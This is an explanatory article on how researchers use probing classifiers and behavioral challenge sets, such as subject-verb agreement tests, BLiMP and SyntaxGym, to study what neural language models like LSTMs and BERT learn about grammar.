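# Behavioral Challenge Sets and Probing in the Analysis of Neural Language Models

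## Challenge sets and probes: what each one measures

Probing and behavioral challenge sets are two methods for studying what a neural language model has learned about language. Researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, on the model's internal states to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, without changing the model itself. A challenge set, also called a test suite, is a set of inputs built to test the model's outputs on chosen phenomena or suspected errors, without trying to match how often those phenomena occur in ordinary text. The two methods can give different results because a probe may easily predict a property from the model's internal states even when that property has no effect on the model's answers.

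### Language models and their internal states

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The classic kind works from left to right: given the words so far, it assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a sentence is the product of these steps:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

A neural model computes a vector (a list of numbers, often several hundred) for each word at each of its layers. These vectors are called internal states, hidden states or representations. Earlier language software often used features that people could understand, such as syntactic categories, and in theory one could look up how much weight the system gave to each. It is harder to tell what happens in a network that learns everything between input and output from examples. Belinkov and Glass (2018) point out in *Analysis Methods in Neural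 Language Processing* that much analysis work therefore looks for the older linguistic concepts in neural models.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the Google model of the same name, which much of this research analyzes. In pretraining, the first phase of training on unlabeled text, the training program picks 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. The program replaces 80 percent of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10 percent with a random token, and leaves 10 percent unchanged. It doesn't mask them all because the mask symbol does not appear in later training on real tasks. BERT also learns to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. The text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words). It had no grammatical labels, so any information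 about subjects and verbs in BERT's internal states is a by-product of these two exercises.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on labeled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues put a special marker at the start of every input and use the final vector at that position, $C$, to represent the whole input. One new layer, a weight matrix $W$ with one row per label, turns $C$ into label probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$. The smaller of their two main models has 110 million parameters and uses vectors of 768 numbers, so a task with three labels adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights. Fine-tuning adjusts these new weights and all 110 million pretrained parameters. Probing also puts a small classifier on top of a large model, but it leaves the large model's weights unchanged.

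### Natural language inference and MNLI

Many of the best-known challenge sets test models on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral toward a hypothesis. For example, the premise "A man is playing the cello in the street" entails "Someone is making music", contradicts "The street is empty", and is neutral toward "The man plays for a living".

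The usual training data for this task is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 examples, of which about 393,000 are training pairs. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), a competition built on the corpus, reports that crowd workers received a premise from one of ten genres of written and spoken English, wrote a hypothesis in response, and supplied the label. The three labels are equally common, so blind guessing scores about a third. Only five genres have training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five, and the "mismatched" test set on the other five.

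The larger BERT model, with 24 layers and 340 million parameters, scored 86.7 percent on the matched set and 85.9 percent on the mismatched one. The best system before OpenAI's GPT had scored 80.6 and 80.1, and GPT had scored 82.1 and 81.4. After gains like these, it was natural to ask what the models had learned to achieve them.

### One probe, step by step

*Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT* (Vanmassenhove, Du and Way, 2017) shows the whole procedure on a small scale. The English simple past can correspond to either of two common French past tenses. "It exploded" becomes *Ça a explosé*, in the passé composé, which presents the event as complete. "I owned a car" becomes *Je possédais une voiture*, in the imparfait, which presents the state without marking its beginning or end. Other words in the sentence can change which tense is needed, so "I owned a car for two years" takes the passé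 composé. A translation system therefore needs information about the entire sentence, and the researchers examined whether their neural system had it.

They trained the system on three million pairs of film subtitles and then made no further changes to it. They collected English sentences of at most ten tokens and automatically labeled each one according to which of the two tenses its existing French translation used. They ran 40,000 of these sentences through the encoder, the half of the network that reads the English, and recorded its output vector for each. They then trained a logistic regression on those vectors. This type of classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and converts it into a probability. The classifier predicted the right tense for 90.95 percent of 2,000 test sentences.

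By comparison, always guessing the more common tense would have scored 64.55 percent, so the vectors clearly contained some information about tense. But some of the probe's accuracy could have come from recognizing verbs that nearly always take the same French tense. When the researchers kept only verbs that took each tense 40 to 60 percent of the time, the probe's accuracy fell to 77.10 percent, against a baseline of 72.60 percent.

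*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews further checks of this sort. A probe can recover a surprising amount of information even from the states of a randomly initialized network. A probe may also learn the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with control tasks, in which every word type gets a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity, while more powerful probes often had high accuracy but low selectivity.

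A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from a model's internal states, whether or not the model uses it. Taken alone this is a weak condition. Write $x$ for the input sentence, $h$ for the states that the model computes from it, and $z$ for the property. The states cannot contain more information about the property than the sentence did:

$$I(h;z)\le I(x;z)$$

Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that, under mild assumptions, a model's states contain as much information about any property of a sentence as the raw text does. Models can still differ in extractability, or how easily a probe recovers the property. Voita and Titov proposed measuring extractability in bits, as the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A property stored in a form that is hard to extract needs a longer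 message, even if a large enough probe eventually gets every label right.

### One challenge-set item, step by step

*Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick, 2020), a tutorial at the main computational linguistics conference, uses this item: "The boy by the boats is/are smiling." The two versions form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect, only one of which is acceptable. Given "The boy by the boats", a left-to-right language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. It passes if it assigns "is" a higher probability than "are". The tester doesn't need to train an extra classifier or access the model's internal states.

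Subject-verb agreement tests depend on the choice of nouns. Suppose one model makes the verb agree with the subject and another makes it agree with the nearest noun. Both produce "is" after "The boy by the boat", so this item doesn't distinguish them. After "The boy by the boats", the first model still produces "is", but the second produces "are". A noun like "boats", which stands between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. A model could get one item right by luck, so a challenge set repeats the pattern with many different words, and the score is the share of items the model gets right.

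In natural language inference (NLI), each item is a premise and a hypothesis, and the model labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. HANS (2019) tests NLI models this way. CheckList (2020) extends the approach to test many separate capabilities of a system.

Good challenge-set items are hard to write. Belinkov and colleagues favor minimal pairs when the phenomenon shows up clearly in the grammar, because the two sentences differ in little else. Common-sense knowledge seldom fits such pairs, so researchers usually have to compare averages over groups of less closely matched examples, and something other than the target phenomenon may explain the difference.

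### Shortcuts and ordinary test accuracy

Making a verb agree with the nearest noun is a shortcut, or heuristic, meaning a decision rule that works on most training and test examples but is not the rule the task is meant to teach. Shortcut learning occurs when training produces a model that relies on such a rule. Ordinary training does not prevent this because it adjusts the weights to make outputs match labels, and the shortcut matches the label as well as the intended rule does on any example where they give the same answer.

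The trouble is that the usual test set comes from the same source as the training set, so the shortcut works there too. Let $p$ be the share of test items on which the two rules give different answers. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-p)\,a_{\text{same}}+p\,a_{\text{different}}$$

where the two $a$ terms are the model's accuracy on each kind of item. Say $p$ is 5 percent. A model that follows the shortcut perfectly scores 95 percent, because it gets every item of the first kind right and every item of the second kind wrong. A model that follows the intended rule, but slips at random on one item in twenty, also scores 95 percent. On a challenge set made up entirely of items where the rules conflict, the first scores 0 and the second still scores 95. (These are invented numbers. Real models mix rules, and real values of $p$ are often unknown.)

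Testing a model on a new genre may not reveal whether it relies on shortcuts. The premises in MNLI's mismatched set come from genres absent from the training data, but crowd workers wrote the hypotheses under the same instructions. If their writing habits created a shortcut in the training data, it would probably work on the mismatched set too. BERT scores less than a point lower on the mismatched set than on the matched set, which is good evidence that it copes with new genres but much weaker evidence that it learned inference.

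A probe might also miss the problem. The states of the nearest-noun model may well contain the number of "boy" in a form that a linear classifier can read, since the word is in the input, but the fault is in which noun the model uses to choose the verb.

### From test suites to behavioral studies

The idea of testing language software on constructed sentences is much older than neural language models. Hewlett-Packard researchers distributed a suite of about 3,000 English items in 1987. In 1996 Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, in *TSNLP*, reported on a European project that had written roughly 5,000 items each for English, French and German. They contrasted test suites with text corpora, whose main advantage is that they reflect naturally occurring data, and named four properties that set suites apart:

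- systematicity, meaning that items cover a phenomenon by orderly variation;
- control over the data, for instance a small vocabulary and short sentences, so that an unknown word does not cause the failure;
- negative data, i.e. ungrammatical items that a system ought to reject;
- exhaustivity.

Negative items made up well over half of the collection. The project derived them from grammatical sentences by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering elements, so that "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw". One of the partners ran the French items through a commercial grammar checker and got more detailed results than a single average score could give. The checker handled agreement well but the complements of verbs and adjectives badly, and it often failed to flag ungrammatical sentences.

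In the same year, Cooper and colleagues published FraCaS, a suite that tests meaning rather than grammar, with sections on topics including quantifiers, plurals, anaphora, ellipsis and comparatives. The method was then little used for about two decades. In a footnote, Belinkov and Glass speculate that large-scale quantitative evaluation of statistical systems replaced it, which seems plausible.

Challenge sets came back into use with neural models, mostly for machine translation and NLI. Most of the newer sets are in English. Compared with the older sets, they tend to focus on a few phenomena instead of aiming for exhaustive coverage, fewer include ungrammatical items, and some are far larger. Hand-written sets usually hold a few hundred examples, while programs that fill in templates or search existing text have produced sets of close to 100,000 and, for one agreement test, more than a million.

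Surveys of the revived field covered probing and challenge sets separately. Belinkov and Glass discuss probing in a section on what linguistic information networks capture, and challenge sets two sections later as a form of fine-grained evaluation. *Tutorial Proposal* (2020), the outline for that year's tutorial, lists probing classifiers under "Structural Analyses" and challenge sets under "Behavioral Studies". The division is sensible because the methods need different skills and access to the model. But it also left a gap, and the tutorial's closing slides list the connection between what the two methods measure as an open question.

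### Four possible outcomes

Applying a probe and a challenge set to the same property and the same model can give four combinations of results.

| Probe recovers the property? | Behavior correct? | What this supports | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The information is available, and the outputs are what one would expect if the model used it. | Whether the model does use it. Another cue may produce the same answers. |
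| Yes | No | The failure does not come from a complete lack of the information at the point probed. | Whether the model ignores the information, loses it later, or never had it in usable form and the probe did the work. |
| No | Yes | The model has some way of getting these items right. | Whether it uses a shortcut that the items fail to rule out, or stores the property where this probe cannot find it. |
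| No | No | The results fit a model that has not learned the property. | Whether a better probe would find it, and whether the fault lies with the model or its training data. |

The top row is the easiest to overread, because success on both tests does not show that the model uses the property. A probe establishes only a correlation between the model's states and the property. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the states and observe the output. Belinkov describes two such experiments, with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) shifted a language model's states slightly in the direction that improved a probe's reading of grammatical number, and the model also did better on agreement examples. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech from a model's states and found that high probe accuracy for a property did not reliably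 predict a large drop in word prediction performance after its removal. So some decodable properties matter to a model's output and others matter little, and probe accuracy does not reliably show which.

There is also direct evidence that a model's states can encode a property that is useless for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states.

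For the second row, Belinkov and Glass cite the French tense study, in which the probe recovered the tense about 90 percent of the time. Vanmassenhove and colleagues then had the same system translate the same 2,000 sentences, and only 79.05 percent of the translations used the tense of the reference translation. They concluded that part of the information is lost in the decoder, the half of the network that produces the French.

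The loss is probably smaller than the gap between those two numbers. The probe chose between two tenses, whereas the translation system could write anything. Of the translations, 1,581 had the reference tense and 143 had the opposite one. The remaining 276 presumably had neither in a form that the automatic check recognized, and each counted as an error. Among translations in one of the two tenses, 92 percent had the right one, about the same as the probe. The effect is even clearer in the Spanish half of the study, where the probe scored 87.05 percent and the translations only 57.70. Of the Spanish translations in either of the two tenses, 87 percent were right, and the researchers noticed that the system often chose a third past tense that they had not counted.

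On the fairer count, the translations still score four or five points below the probe when the most predictable French verbs are left out, and the sentences this count excludes may be the harder ones. Some information may well be lost in decoding, but the difference between 90 and 79 does not measure how much, because the probe and the translation system were choosing from different sets of options.

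## Subject-verb agreement tests

An English present-tense verb has to match its subject in number: "the key is" but "the keys are". Subject-verb agreement tests use this rule to find out whether a language model's predictions depend on the structure of a sentence or only on nearby words. In a standard example, the model passes if

$$P(\text{are}\mid\text{The keys to the cabinet})>P(\text{is}\mid\text{The keys to the cabinet})$$

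In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with the subject, "keys". Agreeing with the nearest noun, the attractor "cabinet", would wrongly give "is". A longer item can contain several attractors ("The keys to the cabinet in the room next to the kitchen"), and the right answer is still "are". Any amount of text can come between subject and verb, so counting which words tend to follow each other within a fixed window is not enough in general.

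### A test from Wikipedia sentences

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned agreement into a large-scale test for neural networks. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common kind of language model before BERT. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time, updating its memory after each. It has no built-in representation of phrases or subjects, so it can learn about them only from text.

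Linzen and colleagues searched Wikipedia for sentences of under 50 words with a present-tense verb, cut each sentence off just before the verb, and recorded whether the verb was singular or plural. This produced about 1.35 million problems without manual labeling, because the original writer had already chosen the verb. They trained on 9 percent of the problems and kept 90 percent for testing, since the difficult constructions are rare and they wanted enough examples of each. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues later reused the data in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018) and counted the attractors. Of the 1.21 million test sentences, 94.7 percent have none, 4.3 percent have one, and only 561 sentences have four.

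Linzen and colleagues compared four ways of training a small network with 50 hidden units, i.e. a memory of 50 numbers.

| Training objective | Example input | What the network learns to predict | Errors on all test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The keys to the cabinet | Whether the next verb is singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | The keys to the cabinet [is/are] | Which form of the given verb is right | 0.80% |
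| Grammaticality judgment | The keys to the cabinet are here. | Whether the sentence is grammatical | 2.5% |
| Language modeling | The keys to the cabinet | The next word | 6.78% |

With the first three objectives, the network gets labels about grammar during training. With the last, it gets only ordinary text. All four error rates look low, but a baseline network that received nothing except the common nouns of each sentence, in order, made only 4.2 percent errors. About 95 percent of the problems are therefore solvable from the nouns alone, and the language model did worse than that. (The noun-only network had labels to learn from, so the comparison is a little unfair to the language model.)

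Sentences with attractors separate the networks much more clearly. The number prediction network made 4.1 percent errors with one attractor and 17.6 percent with four. A nearest-noun rule would get all of these sentences wrong, and the noun-only baselines had error rates of up to 84 percent with four attractors. Error rates also depended on the kind of phrase between subject and verb. With a single attractor, the number prediction network made 3.2 percent errors when there was no relative clause, 9.9 percent when a word such as "that" introduced one, and 25 percent when the relative clause lacked such a word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". The network apparently relied heavily on small grammatical words to identify the subject.

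The language model did far worse. According to Jia (2019), a Stanford reading-group post on the work of Linzen and Kuncoro, its error rate was about 33 percent with one attractor and about 70 percent with four, the latter worse than chance. The model's small size might have explained this, because it had to choose among 10,000 words with the same 50 units that the other networks used for a two-way choice. Linzen and colleagues therefore tested a Google language model with 1.04 billion parameters. It still made errors 28.5 percent of the time with one attractor, and with four it did worse than always guessing "singular". They concluded that an LSTM can learn a good deal of grammatical structure if its training targets that structure directly, but that next-word prediction alone is insufficient.

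### Larger networks and nonsense sentences

Two papers from 2018 overturned the second half of that conclusion. Kuncoro and colleagues trained LSTM language models with more hidden units on the same Wikipedia data. According to Jia, the model with 350 units had an error rate of 3.0 percent with one attractor and 13.8 percent with four, slightly better than the 2016 network that had learned from number labels. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text (lower is better), would hardly have revealed the difference, since it differed by only about 10 percent between a model with 50 units and one with 150. Size did not fully explain the results, since a model trained on a billion words, mostly of news, had an error rate of 20 percent with four attractors.

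A model can sometimes pass an agreement test by relying on meaning instead of grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it can get the verb right by encoding that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed such cues by replacing every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The new sentence is meaningless, but the grammar still requires "finds" rather than "find". They took the original sentences from treebanks (collections of text with grammatical annotation) in four languages, kept only cases with at least three words between the two agreeing words, and made nine nonsense versions of each. Besides subjects and verbs,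 the tests covered other pairs that agree in number, such as adjectives and nouns in Russian.

The models were LSTMs trained only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. As a baseline, Gulordava and colleagues used a conventional model based on the frequencies of five-word sequences.

| Language | Original sentences in the test | LSTM accuracy, original | LSTM accuracy, nonsense | Five-word baseline, nonsense |
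|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% | 52.8% |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% | 43.4% |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% | 61.7% |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% | 56.8% |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points when words were replaced to make the sentences meaningless, which suggests that the LSTMs had used some of the cues that the replacement removed. They kept most of their ability, though, and part of the drop probably has another cause. Gulordava and colleagues gave the Italian sentences to native speakers, who chose the right form in 94.5 percent of the original sentences and 88.4 percent of the nonsense ones, a drop about as large as the model's. Some nonsense sentences are misleading. For example, in an Italian phrase meaning "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both the speakers and the model tended to attach "pedestrian" to "rules".

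The English result deserves less weight because the test had only 41 original sentences, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and some items were ambiguous. For example, after "if you have any questions or", the word "needs" was counted as wrong but is acceptable as a noun. Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English model on a sample of the 2016 Wikipedia test, where it performed nearly as well as the network trained with number labels. They tentatively concluded that a network trained only to predict words can build abstract grammatical representations.

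They also found that LSTMs with lower perplexity tended to do better at agreement, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78 depending on the language. This pattern doesn't hold across different designs. Kuncoro and colleagues tested a recurrent neural network grammar, which builds a tree of phrases as it reads and computes one vector for each finished phrase. Its perplexity was somewhat worse than the LSTM's (77.9 against 72.6), but its error rate with four attractors was only 7.1 percent, according to Jia. An ordinary LSTM that received the same trees as text did no better than one without them, so the improvement came from computing with phrases rather than from grammatical annotation alone.

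### BERT on the same tests

BERT has no recurrent memory and represents word order only through position embeddings. Goldberg (2019) had expected this to hurt its performance on agreement. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, he masked the verb in each sentence and compared BERT's scores for the right and wrong forms, without fine-tuning. On the Wikipedia sentences, the smaller BERT model was right 97 percent of the time with either one or four attractors. On the English nonsense sentences, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the LSTM. The larger BERT model was no better and often slightly worse.

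| Model | Training | Errors, one attractor | Errors, four attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units (Linzen and colleagues) | Number labels | 4.1% | 17.6% |
| LSTM, 50 units (Linzen and colleagues) | Next word | about 33% | about 70% |
| LSTM, 350 units (Kuncoro and colleagues) | Next word | 3.0% | 13.8% |
| BERT, smaller model (Goldberg) | Masked words | 3% | 3% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others. BERT's input includes the words after the verb as well as those before it, and BERT was trained on more text. Goldberg removed sentences with "is" or "are" from the Wikipedia set because a noun after the verb can reveal whether the verb is singular or plural, and he also dropped verbs that BERT's vocabulary splits into pieces. These differences probably favor BERT overall, but its error rate did not rise with the number of attractors, which is hard to explain if it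 was relying on nearby nouns.

### The first-noun objection

"Cabinet" separates the subject from the nearest noun, but "keys" is also the first noun in the sentence. A model could ignore structure altogether, store the number of the first noun and use it when a verb comes up. Other sentence beginnings separate this rule from the correct one:

| Sentence beginning | Agree with the subject | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the first noun |
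|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
| Beside the cabinets, the key | is | is | are |
| Beside the cabinets, the key to the rooms | is | are | are |

Kuncoro and colleagues found that the subject is the first noun in around 80 percent of the Wikipedia sentences with several attractors, so the first-noun rule would get at least that share right. Their LSTM was right in about 86 percent of the sentences with four attractors, a much smaller improvement over the first-noun rule than over the nearest-noun rule, which scores 0 percent. They then built a control condition that broke the link between subject and first noun. In *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, Baroni (2021) reports that in this condition LSTMs made the verb agree with the first noun in some constructions, even though it was not the subject.

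An earlier experiment was more favorable, at least for a network trained with number labels. Linzen and colleagues compared beginnings like "The toys of the boy", where the next verb agrees with "toys", with beginnings like "The toys that the boy", where it agrees with "boy". They wrote 40 of each type, with all combinations of singular and plural. A rule of agreeing with the first noun would get all of the "of" items right but only half of the "that" items, and a rule of agreeing with the nearest noun would do the reverse. The network got all 40 "of" items and 37 "that" items right. This ability was fragile, however. In "The houses that the man from the office across the street", the network first predicted a singular verb, which was correct, but then drifted back to the plural.

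For BERT, the best evidence comes from sentence pairs that Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated automatically in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. In "The game that the guards hate is bad", the outer verb "is" agrees with the first noun, and the inner verb "hate" agrees with the second. When the two nouns differ in number, a first-noun rule would get the inner verb wrong, and a nearest-noun rule would get the outer verb wrong. Goldberg reports that the smaller BERT model was right on 89 percent of the outer verbs and 95 percent of the inner ones. The LSTM that Marvin and Linzen tested scored 50 percent on the outer verbs and 84 percent on the inner ones, roughly as expected from a model that relies on the nearest noun. People scored 85 percent on the outer verbs and 78 percent on the inner ones.

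BERT's scores are therefore hard to attribute to either positional rule, while the LSTMs seem to have combined real sensitivity to structure with shortcuts. Even when a network learns a correct rule, it may not be the rule a human learner would find. *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) showed that recurrent networks also learn number agreement in sentence structures that no natural language has and that people struggle to process.

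### Probing and changing the number information

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, looked for number information inside the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. They ran the model on 1,000 sentences with exactly five words between subject and verb, recorded its internal states at every word, and labeled those states by whether the main verb was singular or plural. They then trained a separate linear probe on each of ten components, five in each of the network's two layers.

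The probes worked best on the second layer. The probe on that layer's memory averaged 91 percent accuracy over the sentence when the LSTM went on to choose the right verb, and 65 percent when it chose the wrong one. The gap was already present at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, so some of the errors began with a poor encoding of the subject itself. A probe trained on the states at the subject also did badly on states a few words later, but probes trained at those later positions could still recover the subject's number, so the network had changed how it stored the information. A single probe applied throughout the sentence might have wrongly suggested that the information had disappeared.

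To test whether the network used what the probes read, Giulianelli and colleagues stopped it just after the subject and changed its states. For each state $h$ they computed the probe's error $L$ relative to the correct number $y$ and took a step in the direction that reduced it:

$$h' = h-\eta\,\nabla_h L(\text{probe}(h),y),\qquad \eta=0.5$$

The network then read the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on the original English sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on the nonsense sentences. The first gain amounts to only three of 41 sentences, and the second to about 18 of 369. The method needs the right answer for every sentence, so it isn't a practical way to improve a language model. But the change affected the network's prediction of the verb several words later, while its predictions for ordinary text stayed about the same. This is reasonable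 evidence that the probes had picked up information that the network uses.

Probe results do not always match a network's behavior. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a network that learned to restore missing Basque suffixes that mark case and number. Probes could largely recover the information needed for the right suffix even where the network had produced a wrong one. The probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of this information themselves.

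### Two units that carry number

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz et al., 2019) tested the same English LSTM by setting each of its 1,300 hidden units to zero, one at a time, and rerunning agreement tests. Only two units, when removed, consistently reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences to around chance. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2 to 54.2 percent. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0 to 48.0 percent. Unit 988 matters only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. Removing either made little difference when the subject and verb were close together.

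An LSTM unit can hold on to information because of the way it updates its memory $C_t$ at each word:

$$C_t=f_t\,C_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new candidate value $\tilde{C}_t$ enters. Both lie between 0 and 1. At the subject, the number unit replaces its old content with the new number. Until the verb arrives, $f_t$ stays near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, so the attractor cannot overwrite the number. Another unit tracks the phrase between subject and verb and has strong connections to the number units, so the timing of the gates seems to depend on sentence structure.

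Lakretz and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the rest of the network, leaving out the two number units. The probe could still recover the subject's number for several words, but at the attractor it began to predict the attractor's number instead. The same network therefore contained both rules, with many units together encoding the most recent noun's number and two units preserving the subject's. A probe applied to the whole network at an early position would have easily recovered the subject's number without showing which mechanism the information came from.

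This account led to a new behavioral prediction, which Baroni describes. In "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired", the network has to keep track of two subjects at once, but it has only one mechanism for long distances. That mechanism is already in use for "kid", so the network should get "is" right and make its mistakes on "like", even though "dogs" is much closer to its verb than "kid" is. Lakretz and colleagues found this pattern in LSTMs and, more weakly, in people. *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* also found a limit on nesting. Recurrent networks handled longer distances between subject and verb than any in their training data, but none systematically handled deeper nesting.

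### Which encoding of number BERT uses

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, asked whether the number information that probes find in BERT is the information BERT uses to choose a verb. They trained a linear probe to predict number and took its weight vector $\theta$. From each state $r$ they then removed everything that lies along $\theta$:

$$r'=\left(I-\frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\right)r$$

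Once the direction that a linear probe uses to predict number is erased, that probe no longer works, but other directions may still hold number information. A new probe was therefore trained on what remained, and the procedure was repeated until no linear probe could recover number. If BERT relies on the erased information, its agreement accuracy should fall.

When Lasri and colleagues erased number encodings from BERT, agreement accuracy fell only if the encoding matched the position. Erasing the encoding learned from nouns damaged agreement at the subject but had little effect at the verb. Erasing the encoding learned from verbs had no such effect at the subject. BERT therefore stores number differently for nouns and verbs. An ordinary probe could easily have missed this. A single probe trained on nouns and verbs together recovered number almost perfectly, as if they shared one encoding,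 but erasing what it found harmed agreement at the subject and did little at the verb.

The subject's number was almost perfectly decodable in all 12 layers of the smaller BERT model, but erasing it at the subject reduced agreement accuracy only up to layer 8. By then the information had reached the verb's position, where erasing it reduced accuracy only after layer 9. In the top layers, a probe on the subject therefore recovers information that no longer affects the choice of verb.

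They also examined how number information travels from the subject to the verb. BERT's attention mechanism lets the computation at one position use the states at other positions. Blocking the direct route from the subject to the verb lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points, while blocking every position from using the subject lowered it by up to about 40. Most of the number information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

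### Agreement in many languages

Most of this work on internal mechanisms is about English, but behavioral tests cover many more languages. *RuBLiMP* (2024) describes an earlier suite, CLAMS, which was built by translating English words and adapting English templates. It covers several kinds of subject-verb agreement in English, French, German, Hebrew and Russian. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet et al., 2025) contains 128,321 automatically constructed minimal pairs in 101 languages. The pairs test agreement in number, person and gender, and 90 of the languages have pairs for subject-verb number agreement. Indo-European languages are overrepresented, partly because the treebanks contain more of them and partly because this kind of agreement is more common in those languages.

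The test is now easy for well-resourced languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls it fairly simple and cites an average of 95.8 percent across European languages for models with 125 million parameters, about the size of the smaller BERT. That average is close to what the noun-only baseline scored on Wikipedia in 2016. If attractors are as rare in the treebanks as they were in the Wikipedia data, a model could reach that average by relying heavily on nearby nouns, so scores on sentences with attractors would be more informative. The suite is named after BLiMP, an English collection that covers many phenomena besides agreement.

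## BLiMP: minimal pairs across English grammar

Agreement is a small part of English grammar, and a model that handles it well may still fail on questions, pronouns or negation. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, applies the method of the agreement tests to twelve areas of grammar. Each item is a minimal pair, and a model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the acceptable sentence. Researchers still disagree about whether this comparison can show that a model has learned grammar.

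### From single verbs to whole sentences

The 2016 agreement test compared two forms of one verb after the same beginning, but some rules of grammar can't be tested that way. "Ever" is a negative polarity item, which is roughly a word that needs a negation earlier in the sentence. "No students have ever lived here" is fine, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not. These sentences differ in their first word, but the error only appears at "ever". So in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of complete sentences. They wrote templates, and a program filled them with every combination of words from short lists, producing about 350,000 pairs for agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", and negative polarity items.

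Their LSTM got 94 percent of the simplest agreement pairs right but only 83 percent of the simplest reflexive pairs, while people scored 96 percent on both. With a relative clause between the pronoun and the noun it refers to, the LSTM fell to 55 percent and people to 87. Accuracy also depended on the pronoun. In the simple sentences, a second network, also trained to label words with grammatical categories, was always right with "himself" and "themselves" but scored only 49 percent with "herself".

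The negative polarity items did not work well as a test. A baseline model that used only the frequencies of five-word sequences got 6 percent of the simple pairs right, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is probably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students", which gave the opening of the wrong sentence a higher probability. The LSTM's score of 40 percent is therefore hard to interpret. Its word-by-word probabilities suggest that it did give "ever" a higher probability in the correct sentence, but not by enough to offset the difference at the beginning.

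### SyntaxGym: several versions of one item

One way to deal with such frequency effects is to compare more than two sentences. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, assembled 34 test suites that work this way, known as SyntaxGym after an online platform for running them. Most suites have 20 to 30 items, and each item comes in several versions. Instead of whole sentences, the tests compare the surprisal of a critical word or phrase, which is higher the less the model expected it:

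$$S(w\mid C)=-\log_2 P(w\mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the text before the word $w$. One suite uses garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong structure at first. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", "kicked" looks like the main verb until "found" appears. The item has four versions:

| Version | Text up to the critical word | Could the first verb be the main verb? |
|---|---|---|
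| A | The child kicked in the chaos **found** | Yes |
| B | The child forgotten in the chaos **found** | No, because of the form "forgotten" |
| C | The child who was kicked in the chaos **found** | No, because of "who was" |
| D | The child who was forgotten in the chaos **found** | No, for both reasons |

A model passes the item only if its surprisal at "found" meets all three conditions:

$$S_B<S_A,\qquad S_C<S_A,\qquad S_C-S_D<S_A-S_B$$

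The last condition is that changing the verb should help less when "who was" has already made the structure clear. Suppose a model gave "found" a higher probability after "forgotten" than after "kicked" for reasons unrelated to grammar. Changing the verb would then make about the same difference with and without "who was", and the model would fail this condition.

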